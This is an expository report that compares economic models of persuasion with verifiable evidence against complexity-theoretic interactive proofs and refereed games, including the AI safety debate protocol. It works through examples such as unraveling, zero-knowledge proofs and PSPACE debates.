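# Economic models of persuasion with evidence and computational models of competing provers

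## Two ways to model a judge who depends on interested parties

Economists and theoretical computer scientists both study how a judge can decide a question while depending on people or machines that care about the outcome. Economists ask what evidence a seller, a litigant or a job applicant will show, and what a sensible listener will conclude from it. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, ask which questions a weak computer can settle by questioning powerful computers that may lie. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have drawn on this work in complexity theory to design debates between AI systems, with a person or a weaker system as judge.

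The fields use different words for the same roles. Below, a *party* is whoever tries to persuade. Economists call this role the "sender" or "agent", complexity theorists the "prover", and researchers on AI debate the "debater". The *judge* is whoever must decide. Economists call this role the "receiver" or "principal", and complexity theorists the "verifier" or "referee".

A single dispute can illustrate both fields. A contractor has billed a client for moving earth on a large site, using a calculation of about a million steps to convert survey readings into a sum of money. The contractor says the result is right, the client says it is wrong, and the judge has one afternoon to decide.

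### The dispute as a game of evidence

An economist starts from what the judge does not know. Suppose the survey readings are the contractor's own records and the judge has never seen them. The economist represents the contractor's private information by his *type*, t, which specifies whether the calculation is right and what he can prove about it. Say that in 30 of 100 such disputes the calculation is right and the contractor holds a log of the readings with an independent surveyor's signature. In 10 it is right but he has lost the log. In the other 60 it is wrong and no such log exists. These frequencies form the judge's *prior belief*, and economists usually assume all the players know them.

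The economist then writes down the *evidence structure* M(t), the rule that lists the messages each type can send. The contractor with the log can show it or stay silent; the other two types can only stay silent. Any type can also declare that he is right, so the judge learns nothing from it. In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) explain that a message m proves that the party is one of the types able to send m. This is *hard evidence*, and it establishes its fact whatever the person presenting it wants. Their example is a woman who may or may not play the piano. If she can play, she can prove it by performing a classical sonata, but if she can't, she has no way to prove that, because a pianist can also bang on the keys at random.

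The contractor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge upholds the bill and 0 otherwise, whatever the truth. The client gets the reverse, and the judge gets 1 for a correct ruling. A fuller model would also give the client a type and evidence. The judge upholds the bill if she sees the log. If she doesn't, she infers that the contractor has none, since a contractor with a log would have shown it. That leaves 70 cases, and the calculation is right in only 10 of them, so she rules for the client. Over 100 disputes she makes 10 mistakes, while a judge who heard no evidence and always backed the likelier side would make 40.

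Game theorists call this outcome an *equilibrium*: each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The judge's reading of silence is correct only because contractors with a log do show it, and they show it because she reads silence that way. The definition also allows some odd cases. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a buyer who decides to ignore everything a salesman reports and a salesman who therefore reports nothing useful, where neither gains by changing alone. To exclude such cases, economists who study evidence also require that the judge act on any evidence she receives, even evidence she did not expect, and that her beliefs fit both the evidence and the parties' strategies.

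### The dispute as a computation

A complexity theorist changes one assumption. The readings, the formula and the claimed total, which together make up the *input*, are now all in the court file, and everyone has a copy. The judge has all the relevant information, but answering the question takes a million steps, which both parties can carry out in an afternoon and she cannot. There are no types and no prior belief, and the theorist wants a procedure that gives the right answer on every input.

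In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a procedure that fits, using the example of a long simulation. The contractor states the result at the halfway point, after 500,000 steps. If his final figure is false, either the halfway result is false or something went wrong after it, and the client names the faulty half. The contractor then states the result at the middle of that half, the client chooses again, and after about 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks herself. The method works only if the intermediate results are short enough to write down and the calculation involves no chance.

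Theorists want such a procedure to have *completeness*, meaning that the party defending a true claim can win, and *soundness*, meaning that a false claim can be made to lose, except with a small probability when the judge makes random choices. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, describe the general form, called a *refereed game*, in which an efficient judge exchanges private messages with two parties of unlimited computing power. One party argues for yes and the other for no, and the one who is right follows the rules. *Refereed delegation of computation* applies this idea to commercial cloud computing, where a weak client gives the same job to several servers and finds the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

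In the halving procedure, an honest client facing a false bill can redo the calculation and always name a half that contains an error. This strategy wins whatever the contractor does. It is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative against every opposing strategy. Some protocols for AI debate offer only a weaker *Stackelberg guarantee*, under which every dishonest strategy can be defeated by some reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has the dominant-strategy guarantee, while prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol, has only the Stackelberg one. An honest party with a dominant strategy can simply follow instructions, whereas one with only a Stackelberg guarantee may first have to work out its opponent's strategy.

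The same literature relies on *oracles*, which are sources of answers that an algorithm can query without seeing how the answers are produced. In the theory of AI debate, the oracle represents human judgment. A protocol can ask a person a small question and use the reply, even though nobody has a formula for how the person judges.

### How hard a question can be

An algorithm is efficient, in the technical sense used here, if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n or n² for an input of length n. Adding up a supermarket receipt takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of items doubles the work. Trying every possible selection of items from the receipt does not, because each extra item doubles the number of selections, and 100 items give about 10³⁰. Polynomial time is the usual approximation of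 what is feasible, and the judge in a refereed game is limited to it.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers can be checked quickly. For example, a firm that receives a payment may want to know whether some of its 100 open invoices add up to exactly that amount. Nobody knows a method that answers this kind of question quickly in every case, but anyone who sees the right selection of invoices can confirm it by addition. That selection is a *witness*, a string that lets a fast algorithm confirm a yes answer. The definition of NP doesn't require a witness for a no answer, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every list of invoices with no matching selection.

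*PSPACE* contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go with a limit on the number of turns. To find out whether the first player can force a win, a computer can try the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. The search could take an extremely long time, but the computer never has to store much more than the current line.

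*EXP* allows running time that grows exponentially, as 2 raised to a power of the input's length. Chess on ever larger boards belongs here if no rule ends long games. A single game may then run too long for the PSPACE method, but a computer with exponential time can list every position and work backwards from the checkmates. Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than polynomial time, and most expect each class to be larger than the one before it, though nobody has proved this for any single step.

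### Where the two traditions began

Economic models of persuasion with evidence go back to two 1981 papers, which Ben-Porath and colleagues credit as seminal. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. A judge who, like these buyers, assumes the worst that the evidence allows is called a *skeptical judge*. The seller does best against such buyers by disclosing everything, a result economists now call unraveling. In Milgrom's paper, a salesman has N pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal each one but not misreport it. In equilibrium,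 the buyer suspects that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavorable. Milgrom called such situations "persuasion games" and listed regulatory decisions and courtroom battles among their applications.

On the computing side, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. A single powerful party tries to convince a polynomial-time judge of a claim by answering her questions, and the hope was that she could verify claims beyond NP. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz soon added an opposed party in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (presented in 1988, published in 1990). They began with a trusted helper whose messages an adversary can jam or alter, and showed that this is essentially the same problem as facing several all-powerful parties, which they call oracles, when at least one is trustworthy, at least one cheats, and the judge doesn't know which is which. They compare this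 to a court where two lawyers have spent a long time studying the case, the judge has little time, and one lawyer wants her to get the facts right because his client then wins.

Irving and colleagues brought this model into AI safety. They worried that people who train AI systems by rating their behavior will eventually face behavior too complicated to rate. They proposed training two systems to debate each other, with a person judging which gave the most true and useful information. By analogy with complexity theory, a person can answer polynomial-time questions alone, NP questions by checking a single system's answer, and PSPACE questions by judging a debate. They called these arguments "analogies only" and left open whether human judges behave enough like the algorithm in the theorem.

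### Missing facts and missing computing time

The judge in the economic model lacks facts but can reason without limit. She updates her probabilities without error, works out what each type of contractor would have done, and could carry out the million steps instantly if she had the readings. A faster computer would therefore not help her. The judge in the computational model has all the information she needs but cannot work out the answer, so more documents would not help her. The economic judge still rules wrongly in the 10 disputes where the contractor has lost his log, because reasoning cannot recover it. The computational judge makes no mistakes in the halving procedure if the honest party plays correctly.

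Writers in each tradition have treated the other's problem as outside their own. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who wants to explain to a patient, in detail, his contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical training. He excluded such costly explanations from his model of disclosure, which covers only statements that cost almost nothing to communicate or verify. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only k of the N observations, but that buyer still draws every inference from the k that he sees. Feige and colleagues were concerned with mathematical facts that the judge could not prove for lack of computing power, which they contrasted with problems about the state of the environment, such as the value of a coin. Irving and colleagues also used a coin, noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue over heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. The comparison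 between the doctor and the coin is this report's own, but it locates the border fairly well. The patient could have every fact and still not understand the explanation, whereas a judge who cannot see the coin lacks a fact that even unlimited computing power would not supply.

Real disputes usually involve both shortages, as does some formal work. Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for a judge short of computing time, but the judge in their one experiment was a program short of facts, since it saw only a few pixels of an image. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) lets the parties' advantage be computing power, access to the truth, knowledge of the models under dispute, or any mixture of these. The judge must choose the more accurate of two predictive models, such as two programs that predict how proteins interact, where finding the truth about one protein takes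 an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version, both parties report what they claim are the true values at points the judge has sampled. If they disagree anywhere, the judge pays for an experiment at one such point and from then on relies on the party whose value was correct. This works because at least one party is honest, an assumption that economists who study evidence do not generally make.

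### An open research question

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists the relation between the two traditions among its problems for outside researchers. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of its research agenda that also appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2025, cites Milgrom on verifiable disclosure and Irving and colleagues on debate in the same passage. The institute asks how optimal information revelation by AI systems that may have different objectives interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. Much of the existing work models the bounded rationality of the judge and the parties as limited computing power, and the institute also asks whether other models would lead to different equilibria in the debate game.

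An agenda like this is good evidence that the field's funders consider the question unsettled, though they may have missed an answer. Funding has begun to follow, and the first 60 grants in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues for work on mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and information. The institute's summary of that project covers how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and what designers should let them remember, but does not mention debate.

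*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) comes closer to the question. As in economic models, the judge assigns a probability to each possible scenario but does not know which one is true. She hears two better-informed parties who each want to win, and she announces in advance how she will pick the winner. The true scenario limits the arguments that each party can make, as M(t) does. Heckett and Conitzer present the work as a more abstract contribution to the AI debate agenda, but their model does not limit the debaters' computing time.

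## Hard evidence compared with proofs a computer can check

The closest match in complexity theory for a piece of hard evidence is a witness, such as the selection of invoices that adds up to a payment. A judge can rely on either without trusting the person who supplies it. This report draws the comparison, which is not a result from either literature. It works well for simple proofs and less well for the more elaborate ones that complexity theorists have invented since the 1980s.

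### What a message proves

The piano example from Ben-Porath and colleagues has a type p, who can play, and a type n, who cannot. Let c be the sonata and r be random banging. In the notation of evidence structures, M(p) = {c, r} and M(n) = {r}, so c proves that the type is p and r proves nothing.

The same facts can also be described by listing the sets of types that each type can prove. Type p can prove {p} or the uninformative set {p, n}, and type n can prove only {p, n}. The two descriptions are equivalent if the evidence meets two conditions. First, a type can prove only sets that contain it, so evidence is always true. Second, any type that a piece of evidence leaves possible must be able to produce that evidence.

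Suppose a party claims that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. He names 83, and the judge verifies the claim by dividing 8,051 by 83 and getting 97 with no remainder. Only the strings 83 and 97 pass her check for 8,051, and no string passes for 8,053, which is prime. If the party may also stay silent whatever the number is, composite numbers correspond to the pianist and primes to the person who cannot play. The witness 83 also proves more than the claim, because it passes for every larger multiple of 83 and for no other number. Both of the economists' conditions therefore hold.

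| Economic model | Witness for a yes answer |
|---|---|
| The type t, which the judge cannot see | The input x, which the judge can see but may be unable to analyze in time |
| A message m | A string w |
| M(t), the messages that type t can send | The strings that pass the judge's check for x |
| m proves that t is a type able to send m | w proves that x is an input for which w passes |
| A type with nothing to show | An input whose answer is no |

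The first row is the loosest fit, because a type is private and an input is public. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) narrow the gap a little in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, where they observe that the party's advantage over the judge may be either greater computing power or extra information about the input. For example, someone who multiplied two 300-digit primes knows the factors of the product, however weak his computer is. That knowledge is private in the same way as an economic type.

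### One-sided provability

In the piano example, evidence can prove a claim but not its negation, just as witnesses in NP prove only yes answers. Lipman (2023) gives another example in *Hotelling Lectures*. A man with $20 can prove that he has at least $10 by showing the money, but he cannot prove that he has no more hidden.

Some questions have quickly checkable witnesses for both yes and no answers. Complexity theorists call the class of questions with such witnesses for no answers *coNP*, so these questions belong to both NP and coNP. One example is whether a number has a factor between 2 and 50. A party arguing yes can show the factor, and a party arguing no can list all the number's prime factors, each of them above 50. For 8,051 the list is 83 and 97. The judge checks that their product is 8,051 and that each is prime. Since 2002, mathematicians have had a provably fast method for testing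 whether a number is prime. The judge can also use it without any help to establish that 8,051 is composite, but it doesn't tell her the factors.

Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, describe a dispute over a debt that has the same two-sided form. The debtor has a receipt and a canceled check if he paid, and the creditor has a notice from the bank if the check bounced. Either can find a friend or colleague to testify whether or not the debt was paid. Bull and Watson call a document "cheap" if it exists in every state of the world and "hard evidence" if it exists in only some.

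They also show that a contract can leave a person better off in one situation than in another only if he holds a document that exists in the first but not the second, or the other side holds one that exists in the second but not the first. If the only evidence of a missed payment is a letter held by the debtor, no contract can make him pay more when he has the letter than when he doesn't, because he can always withhold it. Similarly, a factor of a number is useful to a judge only if someone who wants her to conclude that the number is composite has it. Complexity theorists avoid this difficulty in the definition of NP by assuming that the prover always argues for yes.

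### Silence and the skeptical judge

Bull and Watson call the failure to show a document "negative evidence". The judge in the contractor's case relied on it when she ruled against him for not producing a log. Economists' best-known result about evidence comes from applying this reasoning repeatedly.

Suppose that workers are equally likely to have productivity 1, 2 or 3, and that each can either prove her exact productivity or say nothing. An employer pays each worker what he expects her to produce. If everyone stayed silent, he would pay the average, 2, and a worker with productivity 3 would do better to prove it. Silent workers would then have productivity 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a worker with productivity 2 would also prove hers. The employer would then infer that anyone still silent has productivity 1. This is the unraveling result of Grossman and Milgrom. The employer can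 make all these deductions in advance, so in equilibrium he pays 1 to anyone who is silent, and every worker receives her true productivity.

Ben-Porath and colleagues define a skeptical judge as one who, after seeing a message, puts probability 1 on the lowest type that could have sent it. If a worker could prove only that her productivity is at least 2, a skeptical employer would pay her 2.

A judge who checks witnesses similarly rejects a claim unless she receives a valid witness, but she is following a rule and need not believe anything about why none arrived. The employer's skepticism is a belief, and it is correct because workers with something better to show have shown it. If the judge rejects the claim that 8,051 is composite because the party failed to find the factor 83, she has followed her rule correctly but reached the wrong verdict. A judge who reasons like the employer agrees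 with her when the party has unlimited computing power and always wants a yes, because he would then have found and shown any witness that existed.

Unraveling also depends on how the judge's decision responds to her beliefs. Suppose the employer must pay a fixed wage of 1.5 and can only hire or refuse. In one equilibrium, he hires only the workers who prove they are type 2 or 3. In another, no worker proves anything and he hires them all, since their average productivity exceeds the wage. A type 3 worker could improve his opinion of her, but she would gain nothing because she already has the job. Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no verdicts like this one, where an economic judge may accept a claim without any proof.

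For example, only about one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so a judge who relied on that frequency would accept a claim that such a number is composite without asking for a factor. She would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Complexity theorists do not allow this rule because they require the right answer on every input, including the primes.

### Who does the checking

Economists who use these models take the examination of evidence for granted. Ben-Porath and colleagues say that a deed with someone's name on it proves that she has either owned a house or acquired a forged document. The forger is one more type able to send the message, and the model does not explain how the judge would tell the two apart. Many contract theorists assume more, starting from a list of facts that a court can verify. Bull and Watson derive that list from which documents exist and who wants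 to show them, but each document in their model either exists in a given state or does not, and the court spends no effort on reading it.

For a complexity theorist, the main problem is reading the evidence. A question belongs to NP only if its yes answers have short witnesses that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Grossman and Milgrom assumed *complete provability*, meaning that the party can prove any true fact about his type. The computational counterpart, a short witness for every true claim, is probably too strong to assume. If every question in NP also had short witnesses for its no answers, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most theorists expect that they are different.

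The two models also rule out false evidence at different points. In the economic model, a person who can't play the piano cannot send the sonata, so the judge never has to detect a false performance. In the computational model, anyone can claim that 83 is a factor of 8,053, and the judge has to divide, find the remainder of 2 and reject the claim. Because a party can send any string, the table above matches M(t) with only the strings that pass the check. This adjustment is harmless for witnesses of this kind, because checking by division is always accurate, but not when the judge's check relies on chance.

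### Convincing a judge with random questions

A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A party can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming, which is an ordinary witness. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. Even 20 points can be renamed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so listing them all to show that none works is impractical.

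According to *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* (2026), nobody knows a form of short written proof that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. The best known algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It is also open whether a short written proof of non-isomorphism always exists when the judge may toss coins while reading it, according to *Can We Break Fine-Grained and NP-Hardness Barriers if We've Seen the Graph* (2026). There is indirect evidence that short written proofs do exist.

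Goldreich and colleagues found that a party can convince a judge that two graphs are different by answering her questions. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six points, six lines and two lines at every point. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, renames its points at random and sends the resulting list of lines, say 1–4, 4–2, 2–1, 3–5, 5–6 and 6–3. She asks which graph she started from. The party sees that points 1, 2 and 4 form a triangle and answers correctly. If both graphs had been hexagons with different labels, the list would have given no information about the coin toss, and even a party with unlimited computing power would have been right only half the time.

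In the full protocol, the judge sends m such lists at once and accepts only if every answer is right. If the graphs differ, a party who can tell them apart always succeeds. If they are isomorphic, any party succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2ᵐ, which is less than one in a million for m = 20. The judge can easily solve the small example alone, but the method also works when she cannot. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) turns the protocol into a test for AI agents, with seven pairs of graphs that differ by construction. One construction starts from two graphs of 16 points. The points of the first are the squares of a 4 × 4 board, with lines joining squares in the same row or column. The second is called the Shrikhande graph. In both graphs, every point has six neighbors and every two points share exactly two neighbors, so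 counting neighbors does not tell the graphs apart.

This is an unusual kind of hard evidence because it can mislead the judge. Economists require that a judge who sees a message m put no probability on types unable to send it. Here the judge may see a perfect set of answers even though the graphs are isomorphic, because a liar can guess well. An economic model of this proof would have to give each type a probability of passing instead of a fixed set of messages. Complexity theorists cannot remove the chance of error without losing what interaction adds. If the judge tossed no coins, the party could predict her questions, write out the whole exchange in advance and hand it over as an ordinary witness. Goldreich and colleagues also cite a proof that interactive proofs with no chance of accepting a false claim can handle only the questions in NP.

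The proof also depends on the judge keeping her coin flip secret, which is a condition outside the mathematics. A party who saw the result could "prove" that any two graphs differ.

Economists have used random questions as well. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, who credit the idea to Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, type 1 has only document A, type 2 has only document B, and type 3 has both, but there is time to show just one. The judge wants to give $1 to type 3 and nothing to the others. She lets anyone claim to be type 3, then demands A or B at random, paying $1 if the document appears and imposing a fine of $10 if it doesn't. A false claimant would lose $4.50 on average, so only type 3 makes the claim, and the judge learns that both documents exist after seeing one. As with the graphs, a party who can answer every possible question can always answer a random one. The judge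 with the graphs repeats the question until a lie is almost certain to fail, whereas the economic judge asks once and relies on the fine.

When Goldreich and colleagues defined the terms, they warned that an interactive proof for a question's yes answers does not by itself give one for its no answers. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a single party with unlimited computing power can convince a randomized polynomial-time judge of the yes answers to every question in PSPACE, and to no others. Swapping a question's yes and no answers takes no extra memory, so the no answers to PSPACE questions are provable too. Being able to prove only one side is therefore a limit of written witnesses, and letting the judge ask random questions removes it for PSPACE, at least when the party can do an enormous amount of computing.

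### Proofs that keep their evidence hidden

The witness 83 proves that 8,051 is composite by revealing a factor. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the notion of *zero-knowledge proofs*, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true, and Goldreich and colleagues developed such proofs.

In their simplest example, two graphs are isomorphic, and the party knows a renaming of the points that turns one into the other but doesn't want to reveal it. He renames the points of one graph at random and sends the judge the result, H. She picks one of the two original graphs by a coin toss and asks him to show how it becomes H, which he can always do. If the original graphs were not isomorphic, H could match only one of them, and he would fail at least half the time. They repeat this with a fresh H until the judge is satisfied.

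In each round, the judge receives a scrambled graph, H, and one way of producing it. She could have made both herself by tossing the coin first and scrambling the graph it selected. A dishonest judge might choose her question after studying H, but Goldreich and colleagues show that her side of the conversation can still be imitated without the party, by guessing her question in advance and restarting the round whenever the guess is wrong, which takes two attempts per round on average. Since she could have produced the record alone, she learns nothing from it beyond the claim, and she cannot use it to convince anybody else, as she could with a deed.

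Goldreich and colleagues extended zero-knowledge proofs to every question in NP, assuming that secure encryption exists. A party can therefore prove that 8,051 is composite without proving that it is a multiple of 83. In the economists' terms, he proves that the number belongs to the large set of composite numbers rather than to the smaller set that his witness would have established. Some models of evidence assume that a party can be this selective, and zero-knowledge proofs make it possible.

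Zero-knowledge proofs don't protect a party from a skeptical judge. Suppose a worker whose productivity is 3 proves in zero knowledge that it is at least 2. The proof reveals nothing more, but her employer assumes she would have proved more if she could, and pays her 2. The definition of zero knowledge takes the claim as given, so it doesn't cover what a judge may infer from the party's choice of claim.

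Economists have also begun to use these proofs to hide the rules of a transaction from the people bound by them. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) begins with a seller who wants to fix a price in advance but reveal it only if a sale takes place. The traditional solution is a trusted go-between. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the rights to a poem, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that amount.

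In their replacement, the seller writes the price in binary, so a price of 9 on a scale from 0 to 15 becomes 1001. For each digit, she takes one of two publicly known numbers, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1, raises it to a secret random power, and sends the result. The buyer cannot tell which number she used, since both are equally likely to give any particular result. The seller cannot change a digit later unless she can solve the *discrete logarithm* problem, and much of internet security also depends on that problem being hard. If the buyer then says the item is worth 7 to him, the seller announces that there is no sale and proves in zero knowledge that her price is above 7. If he says 12, he gets the item for 9.

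Canetti and colleagues prove that the approach works for any such set of rules, or *mechanism*. The designer can also prove that the hidden rules have particular properties, for example that nobody loses by taking part or gains by misreporting. These guarantees hold only if certain computational problems are hard and nobody has extraordinary computing power, and they allow a small probability of failure, ε. The proof in the price example is therefore weaker than the one in the graph example, because a seller with unlimited computing power could change her price, while no amount of computing power helps a party prove that two non-isomorphic graphs are isomorphic. A list M(t) of the messages each type can send shows this difference only if the type also specifies how much the party can compute.

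Canetti and colleagues remark that zero-knowledge proofs are often difficult to apply because it is unclear which formal statement to prove. They chose mechanism design partly because economists agree on which properties are desirable. Hard evidence in economic models does not require a formal statement. For example, someone who hears a person play a piano sonata can conclude that the person plays the piano without having a definition of piano playing that an algorithm could test.

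## Two opposed parties before a judge with limited computing time

In an interactive proof, the judge hears a single party and can rely only on her own questions to detect a lie. In a refereed game, she also hears an opponent who has as much computing power as the first party and wants to expose his mistakes. Which problems she can then settle depends on when the parties speak and what each can hear.

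### What the judge must achieve

Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, sets out the usual definition, which makes completeness and soundness exact. A *yes-party* and a *no-party* argue over a yes-or-no question about an input x of length n, before a polynomial-time judge who may toss coins. Her procedure works if it meets two conditions for every input:

- Completeness: when the answer is yes, the yes-party has a strategy that makes her accept with probability at least 1 − c, whatever the no-party does.
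- Soundness: when the answer is no, the no-party has a strategy that makes her reject with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the yes-party does.

The error bounds c and s can be as large as 1/3 because the judge can have the parties play 101 times and go with the majority, which brings the chance of a wrong verdict below 1 in 1,000. Gutoski requires only that 1 − c − s be at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. This excludes judges whose verdicts are so close to coin tosses that no feasible number of repetitions would reliably give the right answer.

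Soundness is a weaker guarantee here than in an interactive proof, where no strategy can convince the judge of a false claim except with small probability. In a refereed game, a false claim can easily win if the no-party plays badly. The definition rules this out by assuming that both parties have unlimited computing power, which no real party has. A refereed game can still settle every question that an interactive proof can, because the judge can always ignore the no-party.

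### One message each, at the same time

Suppose a firm has $100 and three open invoices, for $31, $45 and $62. Two parties dispute whether the largest total it can pay in whole invoices is odd. Each party sends the judge one selection of invoices without seeing the other's. She discards any selection that totals more than $100, takes the larger of the remaining totals and checks whether it is odd. The yes-party sends the $31 and $62 invoices, which total $93. The no-party's best even total is $76, so the judge answers yes.

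The judge could solve this example alone, but with 100 invoices she probably couldn't. A single witness would not be enough either, because a selection worth $93 does not rule out one worth between $93 and $100. She is convinced because the no-party would have gained by sending a better selection and did not send one.

S₂P is the class of questions that can be settled in this way when neither the judge nor the parties use chance. Complexity theorists also study a version in which the judge tosses coins and each party may choose his message at random. According to *RG(k): k-turn Refereed Games*, an entry in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, this version covers everything in S₂P and nothing outside PSPACE. Its exact extent is unknown.

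### Taking turns in public

If the parties take turns and hear each other, each can respond to what the other has just done. The standard example is a logical formula in which every variable is either true or false:

There is an a such that for every b there is a c with (a or b) and (not b or c).

To debate whether this formula is true, the yes-party chooses values for the "there is" variables and the no-party chooses values for the "for every" variables. They choose in the order of the formula, so the yes-party picks a, then the no-party picks b, and then the yes-party picks c. The judge puts in the three values and checks whether both brackets are true.

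The yes-party should set a to true, because if a is false, the no-party can set b to false and the first bracket fails. With a true, the first bracket holds whatever b is, so the no-party can win only by making the second bracket false. If the no-party sets b to false, "not b" is true and the second bracket holds whatever c is. If the no-party sets b to true, the yes-party sets c to true and the second bracket holds again. The yes-party can therefore win whatever the no-party does, so the formula is true.

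Whether the formula is true depends on which party chooses each variable. With the same brackets, the formula is false if the no-party picks a and c and the yes-party picks b, which corresponds to "for every a there is a b such that for every c". The no-party sets a to false, so the yes-party must set b to true to make the first bracket true. The no-party then sets c to false, which makes the second bracket false.

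With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values, and the truth of the formula can depend on all of them. A debate takes only 100 moves, and the judge checks only the combination those moves produce. If both parties play perfectly, she can trust the outcome, because the winner could also have answered any other moves by his opponent.

Every question in PSPACE can be turned into a formula of this kind in polynomial time, using the halving procedure from the contractor's case. The contractor claims that *there is* a correct halfway result, and his claim must hold *for every* half the client might choose to attack. A computation with polynomial memory may run for an exponential number of steps, but halving reduces these to a single step in polynomially many rounds, and each halfway result has polynomial length. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out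 who wins a public debate, just as it can for Go with a limit on the number of turns.

This is the case that Irving and colleagues used in 2018. Their theorem is that for any question in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. They write the judge as a function H and the debate about a question q as

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

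where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and each x is one party's statement. A single statement gives NP. Each further statement moves one step up a ladder of classes called the *polynomial hierarchy*, and PSPACE requires a number of statements that grows with the length of the question.

One example from Irving and colleagues is counting prime numbers. Suppose a party claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. He must then say how many lie below 8 and how many from 8 to 15. If he says four and three, his opponent picks the upper group, which contains only 11 and 13. Three more splits lead to a single number, such as 15, that he must call prime, and the judge tests it. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, this takes 200 splits, while the best direct counting method they cite would need about 10³⁰ steps.

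Shamir proved in 1990 that a single party can also convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE question, so adding an opponent does not enlarge the class of questions when the debate is public, but it does make the judge's job simpler. In Shamir's protocol she must turn the formula into algebra and ask random questions about it. In a debate she only has to judge the final position. The theorem works however H reaches its verdicts, so it suits a human judge, whose reasoning nobody can write as a formula.

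The judge may also toss coins in front of both parties during the debate. According to the Complexity Zoo's entry *RG*, Christos Papadimitriou showed in a 1983 paper that these debates also settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

### Questioning the parties in private

Now suppose the judge questions the parties in separate rooms, so that neither knows what she has asked the other. In the simplest version she asks each party one question and then decides. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, writes down the probability that she rejects the claim in a form that covers this case:

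Pr[reject] = Σ π(i, j) · a(k | i) · b(l | j) · v(i, j, k, l).

Here π(i, j) is the probability that she asks the yes-party question i and the no-party question j, a(k | i) is the probability that the yes-party answers k to question i, and b(l | j) is the probability that the no-party answers l to question j. The last term, v, is 1 if she rejects after hearing those answers and 0 if she accepts. The sum runs over all questions and answers. The yes-party chooses a to minimize the sum, and the no-party chooses b to maximize it.

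One party's gain is the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. By a classical theorem, such a game has a single *value*, a probability of rejection that one party can keep the outcome at or above and the other can keep it at or below, even if the opponent knows his strategy in advance. In a working protocol, the value is low when the right answer is yes and high when it is no.

Privacy makes the value harder to calculate. In a public debate, each position can be solved separately because both parties know the current position. In a private game, the yes-party has to give the same answer to question i whatever the no-party has been asked, so his choices in different branches have to be solved jointly. There may also be exponentially many possible questions, which makes even one complete strategy too long to store in polynomial memory.

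Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that polynomial memory is enough to decide a game with one private question to each party, and that such games can decide every problem in PSPACE. A single private round is therefore as powerful as a long public debate. Gutoski's proof of the first result uses a newer method, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the answers that are doing better. The method runs quickly on many processors at once, and a computer with polynomial memory can simulate those processors by recalculating their results instead of storing them. Gutoski notes that the method seems to work only when each party speaks once. In 2010 he described the power of games with any larger fixed number of turns as an open question, and the Complexity Zoo still lists it as open.

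When the number of private rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the input, refereed games can settle exactly the questions in EXP.

| What the judge allows | Questions she can settle |
|---|---|
| One message from each party at the same time | At least S₂P, at most PSPACE |
| Polynomially many public turns | PSPACE |
| One private question to each party | PSPACE |
| A larger fixed number of private rounds | At least PSPACE, at most EXP |
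| Polynomially many private rounds | EXP |

Since nobody has proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE, the gain from extra private rounds is, strictly speaking, a conjecture.

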